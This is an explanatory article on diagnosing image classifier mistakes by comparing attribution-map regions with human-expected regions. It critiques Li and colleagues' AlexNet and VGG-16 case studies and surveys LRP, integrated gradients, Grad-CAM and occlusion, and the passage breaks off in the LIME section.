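# Explaining an image classifier's mistakes by comparing the regions it used with the regions a human would expect

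## Classifiers, labels and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names something in it, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Many of the classifiers researchers have studied since 2012 are convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. Programmers don't write rules for telling a wolf from an ox, so when such a network gives the wrong name, there is no faulty line of code to find.

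Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of AI systems, have looked for the cause of a classifier's mistake in the photograph. They identify which part of the image led to the answer and compare it with the part a person would have looked at. A mismatch suggests a cause, such as a second animal, an object that happened to be in the frame, or a background that usually appears with another class. Repeating this for several networks on the same photograph gives an idea of which cues each network relies on.

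### From pixels to a single label

The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Its first convolutional layer passes a small filter over this grid. The filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters and produces one feature map for each. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and over successive layers the patterns progress from edges and spots of colour to fur, wheels or faces. The network also shrinks the maps as it goes, so one cell of a late map depends on a large patch of the photograph. The maps still roughly preserve position, so the top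 left of a late map corresponds to the top left of the image.

The final layers combine the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum is over all classes. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

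The probabilities must add up to one, which matters when a photograph shows two animals. Suppose the scores are 9 for "ox" and 8 for "gray wolf", with everything else too low to count. Softmax gives 73% to the ox and 27% to the wolf. Lowering every score by five points would leave these probabilities unchanged, since only the differences between scores count. Even when there is strong evidence for both animals, the network can't give both a probability near one. It answers "ox" even if the ox leads only narrowly. *Beyond saliency* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes a photograph like this, whose official label is "gray wolf" but which a well-known network labeled "ox".

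### ImageNet and its official labels

Much of the work on this question uses ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted under nouns. A yearly contest began in 2010 on a subset of 1,000 classes, and papers on classifiers usually call this subset "ImageNet". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the subset was built. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with one official label. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

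A photograph can contain more than its label covers because of how the images were labelled. The team queried image search engines for the name of a class and asked paid workers whether each result contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects. Workers did not have to list the other objects or identify the main one, so if a photograph of a wolf and an ox turns up in a search for wolves, its official label is "gray wolf". When the team checked 1,500 test images, it found five errors, a precision of 99.7%, but this measures only whether the labelled object is present.

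Russakovsky and colleagues were aware of the difficulty. Their own example is an image with the label "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where an algorithm has no way to know which fruit to name. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image, and its main measure, top-5 error, counted a mistake only when none of the five matched. Top-1 error is stricter and looks at the first guess alone:

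$$\text{top-1 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i \neq C_i]$$

where $C_i$ is the official label of image $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the network's highest-scoring class, $N$ is the number of images, and the bracket counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Anyone who wants to explain a mistake starts from top-1 error, because the explanation needs one wrong answer to work on. That brings back the ambiguity that the five guesses were there to absorb.

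In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate, based on 1,000 hand-labelled images, that 30% of the images in the validation set have several valid labels. They also tested 315 networks, taking as many of each network's top guesses for an image as the image had valid labels. Networks trained only on single labels showed considerable ability to recognise several objects at once, though this varied widely between networks. Some top-1 "errors" are therefore correct names for things that the official label leaves out, in addition to those caused by wrong labels.

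### The networks in brief

AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its success led the field to adopt convolutional networks. VGG-16, from Oxford, stacks sixteen layers with small filters. Li and colleagues report a top-1 error of 42.9% for AlexNet and 27% for VGG-16.

Inception networks apply filters of several sizes side by side at each level, which makes them wider instead of deeper. The first, GoogLeNet, won the ImageNet challenge in 2014. ResNet, which won in 2015, adds connections that skip some layers, making very deep networks trainable. Its top-5 error was 3.57%, while *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives about 5% for a trained human on the same task.

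ConvNeXt is a later convolutional redesign of ResNet that borrows from the vision transformer. The vision transformer, which is not convolutional, cuts the image into fixed square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and processes the patches with the transformer design. EVA is a vision transformer scaled up to about a billion weights. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared fifteen networks from the Inception, ResNet, ConvNeXt, vision transformer and EVA families. On a sample of 500 validation images, their top-1 accuracy ranged from 80% for an Inception network to 90% for a vision transformer.

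### Attribution maps, model regions and expected regions

An attribution map gives every pixel or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to the network's score for one class. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that means 50,176 contributions, one per pixel. Measuring a contribution requires a point of comparison. Many methods compare the image with a version in which some or all of the pixels are replaced by a baseline, such as zero, grey or a blur, and the choice of baseline can change the map. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

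The target class is the class whose score the map explains. For a correct prediction, this is normally the predicted class. For an error, it can be either the wrong label that the network gave or the correct label that it missed. In the photograph of the two animals, a map for "ox" shows what supported the network's answer, while a map for "gray wolf" shows the evidence for the wolf that the network found but that was outweighed. The second map is possible because the network computes a separate score for every class before softmax is applied.

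To compare a map with anything a person would draw, one usually has to turn it into a set of pixels. The simplest way is to keep the pixels above a threshold $t$:

$$S = \{\, i : \phi_i \geq t \,\}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. This set $S$ is the model region, and a lower threshold makes it larger. Some methods skip the map and return a set directly. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, search for a minimal sufficient pixel set: a smallest set they can find that still yields the original prediction when every other pixel has the baseline value.

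The expected region $G$ is the set of pixels that a human would expect to decide the label. It may come from a box, a hand-drawn outline, mouse clicks or a record of eye movements. In every ImageNet validation image, workers drew a tight box around each instance of the labelled object and around nothing else, so if an image labelled "wolf" also shows an ox, only the wolf has a box.

Papers use the word "saliency" for two different things. In the study of vision, it means how strongly part of an image draws the human eye. *Influence of Image Classification Accuracy on Saliency Map Estimation* (2018) defines a saliency map in this sense, as the probability density of human gaze over an image, which involves no classifier. In explainable AI, "saliency map" is a common name for an attribution map, as Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability*. The two kinds of map look alike, with warm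 colours on the parts that matter, but the first is recorded with an eye tracker or predicted by a program, while the second is calculated from a network. Visual saliency is the better name for the first. It can serve as a source for the expected region, though an imperfect one, because the parts of an image that catch the eye may not be the parts that determine its label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

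An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the network computed, and plausible if it matches what a human would expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers who confuse the two risk serious misuse. They wrote about language, but their reasoning applies equally to images. People cannot judge by eye whether a map is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the network worked would not need the map, so human judgements and annotations measure plausibility.

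They illustrate the danger with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users do better with this system because they can spot mistakes from the silly-looking explanations, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer. An image version would be a map that highlights the background whenever the label is wrong, which would always appear to explain the mistake.

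Tests of faithfulness change the input and don't rely on human judgment. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used attribution method based on the feature maps of one layer. It compared its maps with the results of occlusion, which masks one patch at a time and records how far the class score moves. On a scale where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the patches in the same order, the rank correlation was 0.254, which is positive but weak.

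Better overlap with the expected region does not always make an attribution map more faithful, as a study of brain scans shows. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet to tell three types of tumour apart on 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with an added objective that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map moves along with the image under flips and crops. The expected region was the tumour as outlined by radiologists. With the added objective, the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of slices, up from 27.2%, but only one of the three faithfulness tests improved (from 0.73 to 0.78). Another got worse (from 0.36 to 0.41, on a scale where lower is better) and the third stayed at 0.57. The study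 used one dataset, one attribution method and a single random seed, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, but they are enough to serve as a counterexample.

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) scored maps of where people had attended for faithfulness to a classifier, as if an attribution method had produced them. The human maps scored lower than Grad-CAM's. They scored somewhat higher when people had been explaining a label than when they had been assigning one, which is a first hint that the expected region depends on the task the human is given.

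Some researchers score a map's plausibility by counting its important pixels inside a human-drawn region, a practice that *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes and warns about. Anyone diagnosing a mistake computes much the same number. A low value may mean that the network used the wrong part of the image or that the map misrepresents what the network used, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. If the network answered "ox" because of the ox, a faithful map for that answer has to miss the wolf. A researcher who chose attribution methods for their overlap with the expected region would therefore discard the maps that locate the cause of the mistake.

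### The procedure and the two inferences

Explaining a mistake by comparing regions takes four steps.

1. Compute the model region. This means choosing a target class, an attribution method and, where the method needs one, a threshold.
2. Fix the expected region, preferably before anyone has seen the map, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a person would have looked elsewhere.
3. Compare the two regions, and identify what lies in the part of the model region that falls outside the expected one. An object or a piece of background there that drives the wrong prediction is a distractor.
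4. Test the suspected cause. If the ox seems to be the distractor, cover it and run the network again.

The fourth step is needed because an attribution map does not by itself establish a cause. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, whereas a causal claim concerns what would happen if someone changed the input. If the label switches to "gray wolf" when a grey rectangle covers the ox, the suspicion has some support. If the label stays "ox", something else produced it. However, a photograph with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything the network trained on, so the rectangle itself may also affect the label.

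This procedure is used to support two inferences. The first is that the network got the label wrong because it relied on pixels outside the expected region. This inference requires a faithful map, an expected region that contains the evidence for the label, and differences between the two regions that are rarer when the network is right. The last condition may not hold. For one of the three tumour types, Akter and colleagues found accuracy above 94%, even though the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices.

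The second inference uses differences between networks to draw conclusions about the cues they use. Li and colleagues drew it from the maps of AlexNet and VGG-16, and Kelly and colleagues revisited the question for their fifteen networks using minimal sufficient pixel sets. This inference doesn't require a human region, which removes one source of doubt. But the attribution method has to work equally well on networks of quite different design, and knowing the region a network uses is not enough to identify the cue. Fel objects that attribution methods show where a network finds its evidence but not what it finds there. Two networks may both depend on the flank of the ox, one for its colour and the other for its outline, and their maps would be the same.

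## How one study explained the errors of AlexNet and VGG-16

The photograph of the wolf and the ox comes from an early attempt at most of this procedure. Li and colleagues, at Stony Brook University and the company Midea, released their study in 2017 and revised it in 2019. The networks they examined, AlexNet and VGG-16, were already old by then, and the team left newer ones such as ResNet for future work. But they drew both inferences, about errors and about cues, using a method simple enough to follow by hand.

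Li and colleagues first use layer-wise relevance propagation to score each pixel by its contribution to the network's answer. They then run the map of those scores through a second algorithm, originally meant for finding the parts of a photograph that stand out to people. They call the result a salient relevance map and the regions it highlights the network's "attention areas".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

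Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the first step as a way of dividing a class score among the pixels of an image. The calculation runs backwards through the network. It begins with the score of the target class, $f(x)$, and treats this as the relevance of the output neuron. (A neuron is a single unit of the network, such as the one that fills one cell of a feature map.) It passes this relevance down to the layer below, then to the next, until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer:

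$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(2)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this conservation of relevance to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current into a junction equals the current out.

Conservation only fixes the total, so the method also needs a rule for dividing up each neuron's relevance. When the network classifies an image, neuron $j$ receives a contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ below it, which is the value of neuron $i$ times the weight of the connection. The basic rule sends relevance back in the same proportions:

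$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 has two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1. The first supplied three quarters of the sum, so it gets 0.6, and the second gets 0.2. An input usually feeds several neurons, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from them. If the first input also gets 0.1 from another neuron, that input's total relevance is 0.7.

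Contributions can also be negative. If they are 3 and −1, their sum is 2, so the first input gets 1.2 and the second gets −0.4. The total is still 0.8, and the minus sign marks an input that lowered the neuron's output. The rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel: with 3 and −2.9, the inputs get 24 and −23.2. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant, $\varepsilon$, that moves the denominator away from zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the shares shrink to 12 and −11.6, but they add up to only 0.4, so half of the relevance is lost. A neuron's bias, a fixed number added to its inputs, can also absorb relevance, so conservation is only approximate in practice.

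Many rules satisfy conservation, but Bach and colleagues warn that not all of them give meaningful maps. Another of their rules treats positive and negative contributions separately, and a common version ignores the negative ones. With contributions of 3 and −1, the first input would then receive the whole 0.8. Researchers are still revising these rules. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes a new one and compares it with older ones on VGG-16. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that researchers have recently used another variant on transformers.

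Li and colleagues give the formula with $\varepsilon$. They keep only the class with the highest probability and set the others to zero, so each map explains the network's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### The context-aware saliency filter

Li and colleagues found the raw relevance maps hard to read. For a photograph that AlexNet correctly labelled "grand piano", the map highlighted many pixels that had nothing to do with the piano. The researchers treated these pixels as clutter because they assumed that a network that recognises a piano must be using the piano's pixels. This assumes part of what the map is meant to show. If AlexNet had partly relied on the room around the piano, filtering out the stray pixels would remove the evidence of that.

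For the filter, they chose an algorithm that Goferman, Zelnik-Manor and Tal describe in *Context-Aware Saliency Detection*. It takes small overlapping patches of an image and looks for patches that are unlike the others. The dissimilarity of two patches is

$$d(p_i, p_j) = \frac{d_{\text{color}}(p_i, p_j)}{1 + c \cdot d_{\text{position}}(p_i, p_j)}$$

where $d_{\text{color}}$ is their difference in colour on a scale from 0 to 1, $d_{\text{position}}$ is the distance between them as a fraction of the image's longer side, and $c$ is 3. If two patches differ in colour by 0.4, their dissimilarity is close to 0.4 when they are side by side, but only 0.16 when they are half an image apart. The division by distance helps to separate objects from backgrounds. A patch of sky has lookalikes all over the image, which keeps its dissimilarity low, while the lookalikes of a patch of a bird are mostly on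 the same bird.

The saliency of a pixel depends on how much the patch around it differs from the $K$ patches most similar to it, with $K$ set to 64:

$$S_i^r = 1 - \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(p_i^r, q_k)\right\}$$

Here $r$ is the scale of the patch. Goferman and colleagues calculate this at four scales, from 100% down to 30%, and take the mean. Averaging lowers the background's values further, because background patches tend to have similar patches at every scale, while patches on an object have them at only a few. The algorithm then treats pixels with values above 0.8 as centres of attention and reduces every other pixel's value according to its distance from the nearest centre.

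Li and colleagues apply the filter to the relevance map, so differences in colour now stand for differences in relevance. The formula measures how different two patches are but not which has more relevance, so an isolated patch of negative relevance can stand out as well as a positive one. A large area of evenly high relevance can fade because its patches resemble each other. Two of the filter's designers later noticed a similar effect on photographs. In *What Makes a Patch Distinct?*, Margolin, Tal and Zelnik-Manor (2013) show a picture of a statue in which the algorithm detects mostly the outline. The filtered values also no longer add up to the class score. A salient relevance map therefore marks where the relevance map looks unusual, which is not necessarily where the image contributed most to the score.

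### The comparison on 500 images

To support the filter, Li and colleagues measured how closely the maps matched human perception. They drew 500 random images from the ImageNet validation set and computed AlexNet's relevance map and salient relevance map for each. They ran the context-aware saliency algorithm on the original photograph and used the result as the human standard. They compared both maps with this standard using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 when they are identical.

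| Image | Relevance map | Salient relevance map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 0.276 | 0.504 | 1.83 |
| Wood rabbit in bushes | 0.049 | 0.083 | 1.69 |
| Average of 500 images | not given | not given | 1.70 |

The index varied so much from image to image that the study averaged the ratios instead of the values. The study took the result as support for the claim that a convolutional network processes images much as human vision does.

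This comparison used an algorithm's output as the standard, and no people took part. Goferman and colleagues built the algorithm to find the regions that represent a scene, which they explicitly distinguish from finding the main object or the points where people look. They tested it against regions that people had selected, but on only 62 images, and they acknowledged that this collection was not perfectly suited to the task.

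The bigger problem is that the same algorithm produced both of the similar maps. In any image, it spreads isolated points into patches and darkens everything far from the brightest areas, so any two of its outputs will tend to look alike. A raw relevance map consists of scattered pixels and has neither property. One could test how much this matters by filtering a map that contains no information about the photograph, such as the relevance map of an unrelated image, and checking whether its similarity also rises. Li and colleagues report no such control, so the ratio of 1.70 could come largely from the filter. The ratio also doesn't show how low the similarity can be. For the rabbit, the index rose by 69% but reached only 0.083, which is close to no similarity.

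### The coach and the cinema

In their first case study, Li and colleagues try to explain why VGG-16 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet, with a top-1 error of 27% against 42.9%. They looked at images that AlexNet mislabelled and VGG-16 labelled correctly, and they present nine of them. The main example shows a red bus with a white stripe in front of some buildings. VGG-16 gave the official label, "coach", while AlexNet labelled the image "cinema".

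The prominent pixels in VGG-16's salient relevance map all lie on the bus, while those in AlexNet's are split between the bus and the buildings behind it. Li and colleagues infer that AlexNet mistook the bus for part of a building, the marquee over a cinema's entrance. They see the same pattern in the other eight images. For example, AlexNet's map highlights both a fish and an anemone in one image, and a lighthouse, a house and a wall in another. They conclude that VGG-16 performs better because it is better at separating objects.

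The marquee is a good guess because it would explain a strange answer and can be tested. If it is right, removing the bus from the photograph should lower the classifier's score for "cinema". Li and colleagues didn't edit the image, so the explanation remains a guess.

The general conclusion has less support. Given the two error rates, AlexNet must be wrong and VGG-16 right on at least 15.9% of the validation images, or 7,950 photographs. Nine of these can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is, especially since Li and colleagues don't say how they chose them. They also omit the most important comparison, with images that AlexNet classified correctly. If AlexNet's maps also extend across several objects in those images, then failing to separate objects doesn't explain its errors.

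The maps might also differ for two other reasons. First, they explain different classes. AlexNet's map is for "cinema" and VGG-16's is for "coach", and evidence for a cinema would include a building. Computing both maps for "coach" would have removed this difference. Second, AlexNet's maps may be less sharp. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied relevance propagation to both networks and found AlexNet's maps blurry and VGG-16's sharp. They used a different propagation rule, so their finding may not apply here, but a blurry map will extend past the edge of a bus whether or not the network can tell the bus from the building.

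Li and colleagues also interpret similar maps differently depending on whether the network was right. They compare their method with Deep SHAP, another attribution method, on photographs that VGG-16 labelled correctly. In a photograph of a recreational vehicle with a motorcycle in front of it, Deep SHAP marked parts of the motorcycle as well as the vehicle, and they blame Deep SHAP. But when AlexNet mislabels a photograph of a recreational vehicle and a motorcycle, and its salient relevance map covers both, they blame AlexNet. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out more generally in *When Explanations Lie* that it is easy to blame the network when a map looks unreasonable, because nobody knows the true explanation.

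### The wolf and the ox

The second case study covers VGG-16's errors. In the main example, a gray wolf in the centre of the picture is running away from a black ox, which is only partly visible on the left. The saliency algorithm highlights the wolf, but VGG-16's salient relevance map highlights only the ox. The network classified the picture as "ox", while the official label is "gray wolf". In eight more errors, the map again highlights one object, such as a helmet, a mailbox or a desk. Li and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 can recognise only a single object and ignores the context, so it misses what the picture is about.

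This explanation does not fit well with the first case study, where VGG-16 succeeded because its map stayed within one object. Here the same behaviour is supposed to explain its failures. If the map covers a single object in both cases, that alone cannot distinguish the errors from the correct answers. The difference is whether the object is the one in the official label.

The picture also contains an ox. Li and colleagues defend the official label by arguing that it reflects human consensus, but the ImageNet workers agreed only that a wolf was present. Multi-label accuracy accepts the name of any object present, so "ox" would count as correct.

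A classifier's relevance map can also differ from the saliency algorithm's map when its answer is right. Li and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a man, a horse and a horse trailer. The saliency algorithm highlights all three, while AlexNet's salient relevance map highlights the horse and the man's hair, which has a similar colour and texture. AlexNet classified the image as "sorrel", a type of horse, and Li and colleagues treat this as a success. They attribute the difference between the maps to the fact that, of the three, only the horse belongs to ImageNet's training classes. When a network picks one object out of several, its relevance map will often differ from a map of everything that catches the eye, whether or not its answer is right.

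The map supports a narrower claim, that the evidence for "ox" came from the ox and not from the background. This is useful because a network could have learned to output "ox" for any image of a field. But the map doesn't explain why VGG-16 ranked "ox" above "gray wolf". VGG-16 may have failed to detect the wolf, or it may have ranked "gray wolf" a close second. A map for "gray wolf" could help distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues didn't compute one.

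Even that map would be informative only if changing the target class changes the map, and under some propagation rules it barely does. Gu and colleagues explained VGG-16's output for a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, using the rule that ignores negative contributions in every layer above the first. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same and showed both animals. If Li and colleagues had used that rule, their map for "ox" would do little to explain why the network predicted "ox".

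Sixt and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the positive-only rule, under which each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers. Repeating this over many layers moves every starting point closer to the same pattern, so the choice of class changes little more than the overall strength of the map. On 200 validation images, maps for the correct class and for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1. Sixt and colleagues reject Gu and colleagues' explanation that the same neurons are active whichever class one explains. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a theory of why such maps look sensible to people even though they hardly change when the network's weights are randomised.

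The basic ratio rule doesn't have this problem. In networks built from the usual components, it gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's value by the rate at which the class score changes with that pixel, and that rate depends on the class. Li and colleagues' formula is the ratio rule with $\varepsilon$ added. If they applied it in every layer, their map for "ox" is specific to that class, and a second map for "gray wolf" would have been useful.

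Gu and colleagues propose a remedy that is useful for diagnosing errors. They compute one map for the target class and another for all the other classes together, then subtract the second from the first. The resulting map for "zebra" showed only the zebra. For the wolf and the ox, one could subtract the map for "gray wolf" from the map for "ox", which comes closer to explaining why the network scored "ox" higher than "gray wolf". Sixt and colleagues caution that subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class but does not fix the underlying problem with the positive-only rule.

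### VGG-16 and VGG-Face

The last case study compares two networks that have the same sixteen-layer architecture but different training data. VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet, and VGG-Face was trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. Li and colleagues gave both networks a photograph of a girl holding a puppy. VGG-Face's map highlighted the girl's face and nothing on the dog. VGG-16's map highlighted the dog's face, and the network classified the image as "Labrador retriever". In eight more photographs, each with a face and another prominent object, VGG-Face's map always highlighted the face, while VGG-16's map highlighted the other object, such as a harp or a pair of sunglasses.

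Li and colleagues say this is because VGG-16 never encountered human faces in training. That is doubtful, because their own examples from the ImageNet validation set include a girl in a black fur coat, and the training photographs came from the same kind of search. A more likely reason is that ImageNet labels dog breeds and sunglasses but not the people in the pictures, so treating a face as evidence for a person would not have helped VGG-16 choose the right label. VGG-Face was trained to tell people apart and has no class for a Labrador, so a map of its top answer could hardly have centred on the dog.

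The result is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that the maps depend at least partly on the weights each network learned. Because the second step uses a saliency algorithm, a salient relevance map could have reflected only what is eye-catching in the photograph, regardless of what the network computed. Two networks with the same architecture would then have produced the same map for the same photograph, but the maps differed for these nine photographs.

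If training data alone can move the region from a dog to a girl, then a difference between two networks' regions is not evidence about architecture unless both networks learned from the same images and labels. AlexNet and VGG-16 meet that condition, since both were trained on ImageNet. But they differ in depth and filter size, among other things, and comparing only these two networks cannot show which difference kept VGG-16's map on the bus.

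## Other ways to find the region a network used

Relevance propagation is one way to find the region a network used for its answer, and another method might have highlighted a different part of the wolf and ox photograph. Some other methods also work backwards through the network. Others hide parts of the image, run the network again and record how the answer changes, so they don't need access to its weights.

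### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes and the others stay the same:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. Training a network already involves calculating rates of this kind, so the map takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It has a value for every pixel. A gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in a pixel, but someone explaining a mistake wants to know how much the pixel contributed to the score.

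These differ when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, once an image classifier has enough evidence for "ox" that its score levels off, the ox's pixels may have gradients near zero, and the largest values in the map may fall on something irrelevant.

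Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one. It turns this gradually into the photograph and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the photograph and the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

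Integrated gradients also has an advantage for comparing networks. Two networks with different weights can give identical outputs for every possible image. Their integrated gradients are then the same, because a gradient depends only on the outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation does not guarantee this, so a difference between two relevance maps may reflect how the networks are built rather than what they compute.

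The main weakness is the baseline. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline, so with the usual black baseline, a completely black pixel gets a contribution of zero no matter how much the network relied on it. The animal that caused VGG-16's mistake was a black ox, so integrated gradients with this baseline could have understated the role of its darkest parts.

Even with a fixed baseline, attribution methods can reasonably divide the credit in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.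 Such choices can make explanations differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to things like parts of objects and still roughly preserve position. The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the target class $c$:

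$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

This is the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of the map, averaged over all $Z$ cells. A large positive weight means that the score rises when the map becomes more active. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps using these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

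Suppose that a network has only two feature maps in its last layer, each two cells by two. The first responds to horns and is active at the top left, where there is an ox. The second responds to pointed ears and is active at the bottom right, where there is a wolf:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the weights are (0.5, −0.2) for "ox" and (−0.1, 0.6) for "gray wolf", the two Grad-CAM maps are

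$$L^{\text{ox}} = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{wolf}} = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

One photograph therefore has two model regions, the top left for "ox" and the bottom right for "gray wolf". *Grad-CAM* shows the same effect on a real photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. Guided backpropagation, a modified version of the gradient map, gave nearly identical maps for the two classes.

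The last step replaces negative values with zero, which loses information. In the example, the −0.6 means that the wolf's ears counted against "ox", which can help explain a mistake, but the finished map has a zero there. The finished maps also don't show which class scored higher. In a network that averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum, the class score is the total of the cells before the last step, apart from any bias. That total is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 for "ox" and −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4 for "gray wolf", so the classes are tied even though the map for "ox" has the higher peak.

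Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as a gradient map, since it needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, but its map has a low resolution. For VGG-16 the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which makes it look smoother and more detailed than it is. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. If a feature map for fur is active on both the wolf and the ox, but the score depends only on the fur of one of them, Grad-CAM highlights both.

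### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

Occlusion, which *Grad-CAM* used as a check on its own maps, scores each patch $P$ by how far the class score falls without it:

$$\phi_P = y_c(x) - y_c(x_{\setminus P})$$

where $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with a baseline value in place of the patch. The map is as fine as the patches, and the cost is one run of the network per patch. Covering a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with separate patches of 16 by 16 takes 196 runs, plus one for the original. Smaller patches give a finer map but may each hide too little to matter. Occlusion also misses evidence that has a backup. If a picture shows two oxen, covering either one may leave the score for "ox" almost unchanged, so neither seems important.

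LIME hides several parts at once. It starts with a separate program that divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of connected pixels with a similar colour or texture. It then switches random combinations of superpixels off, runs the network on each result, and fits a simple formula to the outputs:

$$f_c(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

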